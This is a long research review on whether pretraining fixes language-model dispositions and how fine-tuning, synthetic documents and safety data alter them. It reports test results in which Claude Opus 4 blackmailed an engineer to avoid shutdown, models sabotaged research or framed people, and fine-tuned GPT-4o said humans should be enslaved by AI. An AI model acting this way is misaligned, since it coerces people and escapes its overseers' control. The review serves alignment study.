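Differences in the amount of English may explain some or all of this apparent effect of order. English made up seven-eighths of the training for the models that began with it and only three-eighths for the rest. Harwani and Zheng argue that training was long enough for the models' performance to settle, in which case the extra English should have mattered little. But the largest model saw only about 1.4 billion characters, or 1.4 per weight, whereas the models of Tice and colleagues saw about 80 tokens per weight. With so little text, reading twice as much English could easily still give a model an advantage.

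Harwani and Zheng tested a remedy they call Exposure Therapy, which replaces 30% of all updates with examples from a fixed sample of the later data. It improved the models' English in every case, and also their average performance on all their training data. But this result has the same difficulty. The method raised the English share of the training from about 38% to about 56%, so the benefit may come from more English as well as from earlier English.

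Their experiments on small image networks are closer to a fair comparison. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, items of clothing or Japanese characters. Some trained on correct labels for the first 30,000 updates, and others on random labels. All of them then trained for another 120,000 updates, three quarters of which used correct labels. The first group therefore had 120,000 updates with correct labels in total and the second had 90,000, a much smaller difference than in the language models. Narrow networks that had started with random labels were less accurate at the end, even though they had largely forgotten those labels. The gap was much smaller in wider networks and nearly vanished in the widest.

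Harwani and Zheng suggest that spare capacity protects wide networks from the effects of early training on random labels. They identified the units that responded most strongly at the end of each training stage. In narrow networks, many of these units were the same in both stages, so the later task had to take over units that the random labels had already shaped. Wide networks used more new units for the later task. The language model results cannot confirm that this protection extends to those models, because the larger ones were also trained on more data and so had no more spare capacity than the smaller ones.

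Other work on language models offers some support. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the training text the same and changed only its order. They compared a random order with sorting the text by how early in life people learn its words, how common the words are, or how varied its verbs are. Models with up to about 160 million weights trained more stably on the sorted text, but by 410 million the differences were small. All of the models went through the same stages of learning whatever the order. Sorting also changed when the models saw different kinds of text, with more computer code early in one ordering, so the benefit may not come from the easy words themselves.

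Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, trained models of about 110 million weights on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. One set of models trained on all three languages mixed together. The other set trained on only the main language at first, and then on equal amounts of each. Every model with a given mix saw each text the same number of times, so only the order differed. The mixed version did better in all 15 comparisons, and the gap was largest for the languages introduced late. When English made up 80% of the text, for example, the average score in Dutch was 46.6 with mixing and 40.8 with a late start.

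That resembles the human finding that late starters end up with a weaker second language, though here the late starters had no less practice. But Hwang and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The learning-rate schedule also continued from the first stage into the second. If the rate was falling, part of the disadvantage came from a sensitive period that the researchers had built into the training.

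The best evidence for a sensitive period in language models comes from training them on a task unrelated to language. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) generated random lists of instructions to put a symbol on top of a pile or take the top one off. The models had to keep track of the pile to work out which symbols were left at the end. This task made up about 1% of the training, and the rest was ordinary text. The models had 135 million or 360 million weights.

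Models that had the lesson first were better at questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. On the hardest of three sets of questions, the smaller model gained 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was limited to questions where each step depends on the one before, and it lasted through billions of tokens of text, although the models were no better at predicting ordinary text.

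Shinnick and colleagues then put the same lesson at five points in the training of the smaller model. It helped most at the start, less when it came a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and not at all after all the text. Because the amount of teaching was the same each time, this result fits the definition of a sensitive period better than the other language-model results do. The learning rate does not explain why the late lesson failed, because the lesson had its own schedule and the late version failed even at the best rate the researchers tried.

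Entrenchment is a plausible explanation, since later text could build on what the lesson taught. Two checks are consistent with this. Scrambling the weights the lesson produced, while keeping their sizes, removed much of the benefit in a small test model. A lesson about a queue, where the oldest symbol leaves first, brought no improvement, so the original lesson did more than warm up the network. A late lesson is followed by less text that could build on it, and it may also disturb what the model has already learned. In a separate test with a smaller model, the late lesson left four-step reasoning worse than it was with no lesson.

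### Losing the ability to learn

Entrenchment concerns particular things a network has learned. A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, since the network may still do well on everything it learned before.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity loss in models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly it improved. They then discarded the copy, so the model itself never learned any Vietnamese.

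At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because other languages had taught them something useful. Later they got worse. The two smallest models declined from the first round, and the 83-million-weight model declined from the seventh. The learning rate did not cause the decline, because it stayed constant apart from a short warm-up in each language. The effects were small, though. The largest model improved by just over 1.5% before it declined.

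The time before the decline grew with size. Fitted to the results, it came to

blocks of 5 billion tokens before decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

Doubling the number of weights therefore lets a model read only about 77% more tokens before the decline begins. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making a model larger postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. With the formula's exact exponent, a model with 1 billion weights should begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Tice and colleagues' models have about 7 billion weights and had read only a sixteenth of those 9 trillion tokens by the end of midtraining. They are more than twenty times the size of the largest model used to derive the formula, but if it holds at that size, loss of plasticity is unlikely to explain any lasting effects in them.

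Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they were trained on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining, so abrupt language switches were not essential either. The declining models had larger weights, units that had nearly stopped responding, and attention patterns that had become too narrow or too diffuse, but none of these tracked the decline reliably. The decline is an effect of dose, because it depends on how much training the model has had, though it resembles a maturational window in humans in that learning gets harder with age.

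*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also reports that models pretrained for longer sometimes performed worse after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that the harm appeared in models with 1 billion weights after more than 2 trillion tokens, but that models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent harm after 2 trillion. Both results agree with their formula, though the tasks were different.

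*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* attributes the harm to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same small change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. This matters for the comparison with character, because an adult with a fixed character is supposed to have the opposite problem of changing too little in response to circumstances.

A setting in pretraining can reduce the loss. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

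new weight = updated weight − learning rate × decay × old weight

With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the default weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.004%, and training restores the weights that are useful. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with more decay than the default learned the tasks better, and the best value was three to ten times the default.

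In one group of models, those trained with a weight decay of 0.3 or 1.0 predicted text slightly worse after pretraining than those trained with 0.1, but did clearly better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that decay keeps a model from fitting its pretraining text too closely. In the image networks of Achille and colleagues, more decay likewise made the critical period longer and less abrupt. In both cases, the amount of decay chosen before training affected how readily the network learned from later training.

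### Skills and dispositions

Nearly all of these experiments measured a network's ability to see, recognise speech, predict text or answer questions. A disposition determines which of its abilities a model uses. A model that lies usually has the information it needs to tell the truth, so training it to be honest may be more like changing the label on a picture than teaching it to see detail.

If so, the results on pictures and speech are encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a bad disposition late in training. The lasting effects were in low-level features that much else depended on, and training could easily rewrite the higher levels. A model's grammar and arithmetic do not obviously depend on whether it is honest. But none of these experiments located a disposition within a network, and much more might depend on a disposition that influenced how a model read every conversation.

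The table-filling experiment gives more reason for concern, because early learning survived wherever the later data allowed more than one answer. Fine-tuning conversations cannot cover every situation a model will meet, so a tendency from pretraining could persist in the situations they leave out. This is an analogy from networks that had at most a few layers and did not process language, so it shows only that such persistence is possible.

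Among these studies, the closest to a test of disposition is one of the twelve tasks that Han and colleagues used. They fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 300 to 2,000 examples of safe responses, then gave them 100 harmful requests. A separate model scored how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 4. Here too, stronger weight decay in pretraining led to less harmful answers. Pretraining can therefore affect how readily a model learns to behave safely, even when the pretraining text stays the same. However, the task tested how well the models learned a new behavior, not whether a harmful tendency instilled earlier would survive fine-tuning.

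## Does alignment fine-tuning change what pretraining formed, or only cover it?

Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Researchers disagree about whether it changes the tendencies the model formed in pretraining or only covers them. If it only covers them, they should return in situations that the fine-tuning data left out, or after a little further training on something else. If it changes them, the new behaviour should carry over to unfamiliar situations and withstand later training.

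### The case for a thin cover

In 2023 a team led by Chunting Zhou proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use with people. Supporters point out that a small set of good examples, changes to a few of the weights, or even a well-written prompt can turn a base model into a passable assistant. Critics reply that on many tasks models keep improving through extensive fine-tuning.

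*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the claim measurable by using the length of the program needed to get good results from a model on a given task. The pretrained versions of two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, could already reach strong performance, but after post-training far shorter programs were enough. On this measure, post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach.

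Fine-tuning changes how pretrained models rank on some abilities. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine different mixtures of text and code, then gave them all the same fine-tuning. The correlation between the mixtures' scores before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.49 for models with 240 million weights and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. It was high for science and common-sense questions and low for fine points of meaning, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing.

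The evidence that fine-tuning only covers the dispositions formed in pretraining comes mostly from how easily good behaviour fails. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data, and sometimes even harmless data, weakened a model's safeguards. They also cite work showing that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that begins with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal, so a small change at the start can look like a change of character.

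Differences from pretraining can also survive fine-tuning without being obvious in the text a model writes. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with different pretraining schedules wrote almost equally well-behaved text after fine-tuning, but on prompts designed to bring out bad answers, some models still gave such answers a higher probability than others did. Tice and colleagues likewise found that post-training weakened the effects of their pretraining text without removing them.

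### Datasets as springs

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical explanation for this fragility in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if a simple operation can bring it back close to its pretrained state with far less data than the alignment used.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats training as compression. A token to which the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. Better prediction therefore means a smaller file. The theory treats the pretraining data, the alignment data and any later fine-tuning data as one pool, which a model of limited size has to compress as well as it can. When the later data arrive, the model has to lose some accuracy on the rest, and the file stays smallest if that loss falls on the smaller dataset.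 One extra bit per token adds 125 times as many bits over 500 billion tokens as over 4 billion.

The resulting law resembles the one for two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a stiff spring a little and a slack one a lot. The size of a dataset takes the place of stiffness:

size of dataset × shift on that dataset = the same for every dataset

The shift is how much worse the model becomes at predicting that dataset. The models of Tice and colleagues read 500 billion tokens in pretraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. If all of the latter count as alignment data, the law gives

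500 billion × pretraining shift = 4 billion × alignment shift

alignment shift = 125 × pretraining shift

Suppose that later fine-tuning raises the average error on pretraining text by 0.001, which lowers the probability the model gives to the right token by about 0.1%. On the alignment data, the error rises by 0.125, or 125 times as much, and the probability of the right token falls by about 12%. The ratio of 125 is only a guide, since the theorem fixes it up to an unknown constant. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular heavy-tailed curve, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

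The theorem treats the training data as a single pool and ignores order, so its prediction would be the same if the 4 billion tokens of good conversations had come first. Pretraining has the greater influence here only because it is bigger, which gives no support to the idea that an early window closes. The theorem also does not account for the forgetting that happens in real training. The speech models that switched from German to French lost almost all their German, whereas a model that compressed both languages together would have kept some of each.

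Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of the theory. The first is resistance, meaning that a model should move back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned three models from Meta's Llama series, with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights, on ordinary instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved three versions of each model during training. They then trained each version to imitate the other two. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one produced a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-weight model on ordinary instructions, the error was 0.167 when the third version imitated the first, and 0.235 when the first imitated the third.

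The gaps for safe answers were often tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The result also has a simpler explanation. A later version had already trained on all the data behind the earlier version's answers, but not the reverse, which could make going back easier without any pull from pretraining.

Ji and colleagues tested the second consequence, rebound, by training two models to write positive film reviews or to answer safely, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then training them on a smaller number of opposite examples. The models first trained on the most positive or safe examples had scores that fell fastest and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer. The decline slowed after the steep first drop, which the team interprets as the model nearing its pretrained state. The drop was steeper in larger models, and in models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in those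 pretrained on 2 trillion.

Rebound also occurred in reverse, when the researchers trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards, so the pull is not specifically towards bad behaviour. The effect of longer pretraining need not come from a pull at all, since the growing sensitivity that *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports would also produce a steeper drop.

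### A pull in both directions

A model that becomes less safe could be returning to its pretrained state or getting worse in some new way. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples and calculated how far each result was from the base model and from the aligned model, where a distance of zero would mean identical predictions. Because some examples would change the weights much more than others, they compared randomly chosen examples with examples that called for medium-sized changes.

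| Model and examples | Distance from base model | Distance from aligned model | Attacks that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medium | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this training, attacks had succeeded 2.1% of the time on the Qwen model and 3.2% on the Llama model. Random examples left both models closer to their base versions than medium ones did, as elasticity would predict. But the Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version throughout, so it had moved only part of the way back. The choice of examples also made a large difference even though their number was the same, which a law based only on dataset sizes cannot explain. The examples that did the most harm were mainly tasks with very short answers, which clashed with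 the aligned model's tendency to give long answers.

Huang and colleagues propose a different cause for the pull. They lightly trained base models with 2 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, then trained them on 8,192 examples of one kind of behaviour, then on examples of the opposite kind. Models that had learned to answer safely quickly returned to their starting level, however long the first stage had lasted, and so did models that had learned to give bad advice. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the bad behaviour, so it was no more durable than good behaviour learned through fine-tuning.

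In the simplest version of their theory, the pull at each token is

pull = (1 − *S*) × *B* − *S* × *G*

*S* is the chance that the answer will turn out good. *G* and *B* measure how narrow the good and bad answers are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. A negative pull leads away from good behaviour. For example, if *S* is 0.9 and the bad answers are varied (*B* = 0.1), the pull is −0.89 when the good answers always use the same words (*G* = 1) and −0.08 when they are as varied as the bad ones (*G* = 0.1).

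The formula has no term for pretraining. The pull depends on how the model behaves now and how varied its answers are, although the full theory also includes how learning about one token affects others, which pretraining does shape. Huang and colleagues tested the role of variety by training models on a single fixed refusal, ten refusals, ordinary safe answers, or safe answers in ten styles. Models trained on more varied answers became safer and lost that safety more slowly in later training, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. The team did not measure the forces themselves, and it is unclear whether the theory holds for the much larger training runs of commercial models.

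They also found that fine-tuning leaves traces after its visible effect has gone. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until it behaved as it had at the start. It still gave the safe answers a higher probability than a model that had never had the safety training, typically about 35% per token compared with 25%. The longer the safety training had lasted, the faster the model relearned the safe behaviour. A pull towards pretraining alone would not produce these effects.

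The speech models that relearned German faster had always learned it first, so early learning might be especially durable. But the safety training came after a complete pretraining run and still left a trace.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

The most detailed account of pretraining still affecting a commercial model's behavior comes from Anthropic. In one of its tests, an AI agent manages a fictional company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, tried blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

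Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a fuller report in *Teaching Claude Why*, where they consider three explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve other abilities, or safety training might have left a gap in which Claude fell back on its pretraining prior. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model uses tools and acts by itself.

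Part of the evidence comes from a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model. The rate of bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen with more training. This counts against the first explanation but is weaker evidence about the second, because the run concentrated on alignment data and left out most of the training for other abilities.

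Kutasov and colleagues also changed the name of the AI in a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved badly fairly often when the AI in the story was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name instead. They suggest that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude but had less effect on the model's idea of how AIs in general behave.

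To test this further, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, followed by a general set of conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. This model behaved badly significantly less often than one trained only on the conversations, so the model's expectations about AI characters do affect what it does as an assistant. The experiment doesn't show where the bad expectations came from. They think science fiction is the most likely source, but they did not pretrain a model without it, and good stories might help whatever the cause.

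The explanation fits the table-filling networks of Kleinman and colleagues, which kept what they had learned early where later data allowed more than one answer. Similarly, training on conversations without tools did not determine how Claude should act with tools, and more training of the same kind would not have closed that gap.

### Reasons, advice and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of situations much like the tests, each with an assistant that resisted temptation, had little effect. Training worked far better when the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values. The researchers got such answers by adding instructions about honesty or deference to human decisions when they generated the examples, then removing those instructions before training.

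The most efficient data looked quite unlike the tests. In these conversations the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. In one, a power grid engineer wonders whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The table shows the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

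| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in situations like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on 3 million tokens of the advice therefore worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples close to the test, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. For the final version, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

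Training close to a test can also give a false impression of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like these and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Judged by behavior in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5's training had partly covered up the problem, and the advice came closer to changing it.

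The other remedy targeted the pretraining prior. Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and that discussed the constitution or showed AIs acting in line with it. They trained models on these documents, mixed with stories whose narration described the AI's reasons and state of mind. The documents and stories together lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate series of tests, the rate kept falling as the set of documents grew to 350 million tokens. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than conversations with the same information did, perhaps because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents.

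These gains survived reinforcement learning. The team gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with general training only and three also trained on the constitution documents. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout. The researchers had chosen reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result shows that the gains are compatible with such training, but not whether they would survive training that worked against them. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewarded cheating.

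Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but says its checks can't yet rule out other situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. After the constitution training, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had learned some facts about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

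All this training used very little data. Three million tokens is about one part in 167,000 of even a 500-billion-token pretraining run. The spring law concerns how well such training holds up when something disturbs it, so it is consistent with a small dataset having a large effect at first. But anyone who expected late training to be ineffective because pretraining is so much larger would not have predicted these results.

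### Bad behaviour that spreads

Late training can also worsen a model's behavior far beyond the task it teaches. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models they had fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. One such answer was that humans should be enslaved by AI.

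The 20% comes from eight questions that the team selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented almost the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the difference must come from what the code implied about the person writing it. A model that takes flawed code as the work of someone malicious may go on to write as that sort of person on other subjects.

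Nadaf looked for such a character inside a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference followed a similar pattern in four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

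This is good evidence that narrow training strengthened something that was already there. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so part of the protection may have come from preventing learning. The model had also been through post-training, so the pattern may not date from pretraining. In Nadaf's own runs with code, the models trained on the security-course version gave at least as many misaligned answers as the others, so this smaller model did not show the difference in behaviour that supports the idea of an implied character.

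If harmful fine-tuning only removed a cover, the fine-tuned model should behave like its base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared the two question by question, using models with 32 billion weights and several kinds of narrow bad data. On sets of 320 and 1,414 questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores usually differed from the base model's. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the base model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation from question to question.

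The starting model still mattered. Its activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. But the same model gave different patterns of answers after training on different data, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the starting model and the new data both shape the result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which used small models and artificial tasks, found that the share of bad examples in pretraining made little difference to how widely misbehaviour spread from an easy task, but mattered for a hard one.

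### An adult who hardly changes?

Late training can have larger and broader effects on a model than we would expect if the model were like an adult who can learn manners but not a new character. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write careless code can start recommending crimes on unrelated subjects, which does not happen to people. Broad effects can also be good. Training on the advice conversations improved how Claude acted in situations quite unlike the ones they described.

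The idea that fine-tuning only covers what pretraining formed does fit Claude 4's behavior where its training had left a gap. The model had learned to behave well in conversation but fell back on expectations from pretraining when it had tools and a goal. People do something similar when a habit from work fails them at home. Yet a modest amount of well-chosen text partly changed the expectations themselves, without repeating pretraining. The Liberian trial, by comparison, found no clear change in the men's identity or values.

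Part of the difference may be that a base model has many personas. According to the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of them. That would explain why a small amount of data can have a broad effect, and why an unfamiliar name or setting can bring out a different character.

How deeply fine-tuning changes a model seems to depend heavily on its content. Training on a single repeated refusal had a short-lived effect, training on varied safe answers lasted longer, and examples that gave reasons changed behaviour more than examples that only showed the right action. None of these studies moved the same lesson to an earlier point in training, so they don't show whether good behaviour would last better if it were taught sooner. They do suggest that a model changing too easily is a bigger risk for developers than a model resisting change, since further training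 can weaken good behaviour even when nobody intends it to.

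## Does it matter when in training a model is taught good behaviour?

In 2026 several teams put text about good behaviour at different points in a model's training and compared the results. Teaching good behaviour early most clearly improved how a model chooses between values, but it did not consistently improve whether the model refuses harmful requests. Most of these experiments also gave more of this text to the models that started earlier, so they can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

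### Adding well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues asked whether a model comes to act like the AIs in its pretraining text. They had other language models write roughly 11 billion tokens of documents in which an AI faces a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down. The AI behaves well in about half of the documents and gives in to the temptation in the rest. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

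The team then compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which were only about well-behaved AIs for one model and only about badly behaved AIs for the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Before post-training, the version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the version trained without text about AI, 51% for the version whose text included badly behaved AIs, and 9% for the version whose text included well-behaved AIs.

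Some of this could be recall, because the documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 good documents for each. But the other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. On these, the good documents cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad documents made no difference.

All four versions then went through identical post-training. The rate fell to 35% for the ordinary version and rose slightly, to 13%, for the version with good documents, so the gap between them shrank from 36 points to 22. Tice and colleagues suggest that the second rate rose because the safety examples in post-training dealt with users' dangerous requests, whereas the synthetic documents dealt with AIs that deceive people or seek power.

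The model that had read about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that a model that has seen bad behaviour early in training represents it more clearly, which may make it easier for post-training to remove. However, some of the improvement came before post-training, as the model's rate fell sharply in the first 8 billion or so tokens of midtraining. This happened even though 1% of its text was still about badly behaved AIs, and the team found no explanation.

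The results could also be due to chance, because the team trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000. The paper's error bars show how much the results vary between eight ways of presenting the questions, not between training runs.

The test is also far from real use. When a model picks one of two letters, it is predicting what an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with tools and a goal. Tice and colleagues chose this format because models of this size cannot handle longer tasks. The documents seem to have worked partly because they resembled the test. In a side experiment, the team added AI characters to old novels, such as a cheerful and loyal AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*, and this text improved the scores much less. The good documents also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment after narrow training on bad examples.

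### Throughout training or only at the end

To test timing, Tice and colleagues made two more versions of the model for each kind of document. One was trained on the documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of the base model's training. The other was trained on them in an extra stage after midtraining. This stage had 1 billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. They call it the last 1% of training, though by token count it is closer to 0.2%. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents.

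| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Last 1% | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AIs | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
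| Badly behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AIs | Last 1% | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model, in both directions. If pretraining had a sensitive period near its start, early documents should have had the stronger effect. The version trained on them throughout also received eleven times as many, so both timing and quantity should have favoured it. Yet after post-training it beat the last-1% version by only two points, little more than the uncertainty from question wording. When the team repeated the comparison with web text from which AI content had been removed, the last-1% version did better, at 12% compared with 16%.

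The results for bad documents fit a sensitive period even less well. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs from the start ended up better than the ordinary model, while the two trained on them late ended up about ten points worse. If there were a sensitive period, early exposure should have done the most lasting harm.

One pattern does fit the idea that early lessons last longer. During post-training, the rate rose by four points in the model that had read good documents throughout, by 14 points in the last-1% version and by 18 in the midtraining version. But the first model also read more good documents, which could explain its smaller rise as well as the timing could, and a rate that starts at 0.9% can hardly fall.

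The synthetic documents were also much more concentrated in the last-1% version, where they made up half of the text in the last stage, compared with only about 1% of the text in the other versions. The learning rate also went back up to three quarters of its pretraining peak when the last stage began. If the falling rate had been making the model less receptive to new training, this increase would have largely reversed that effect.

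These results are good news for developers, who can add such documents to a finished base model without repeating pretraining. The results are weak evidence about sensitive periods, because no two versions differed only in timing. The midtraining and last-1% versions come closest, since they were trained on the same number of synthetic tokens. The later of the two did better after post-training, by nine points with good documents.

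### Starting safety data at different points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how well models resist harmful requests. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The models read only text that a filter had rated as safe until the researchers added safety data, which they did after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

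The safety data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, the researchers also scattered a special tag through harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag when a text was turning harmful. They use these predictions in a safer way of generating answers called SafeBeam, which writes ten continuations in parallel and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

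The best starting point depended on how the researchers measured safety:

| Measure | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, before or after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary answers, after further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% |
| Answers with SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| Resistance to computer-optimised attacks, with SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |
| Resistance to computer-optimised attacks, ordinary answers | No clear difference |
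| How clearly the model's internal activity separates safe from harmful text | 0% |

SafeBeam relies on the link between the tag and harmful text, and a model trained with the tag from the start has longer to learn that link. Sam and colleagues suggest that for ordinary answers a model may do better if it learns general language and facts first and safety afterwards. That would be closer to a school curriculum than to a sensitive period at the start of life. The models trained without safety data were the least safe before instruction tuning, so filtering out harmful text was not enough.

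The versions that started safety data later also received less of it, with 600 billion tokens in the first version, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That conclusion follows only if more safety data is always better. A model might instead do best with a moderate amount, for instance because too many rewritten passages crowd out other useful text. The middle starting points would then come out ahead even if timing had no effect. Giving the 0% version a thinner mix, with the same total safety data as the 60% version, would have distinguished the two explanations.

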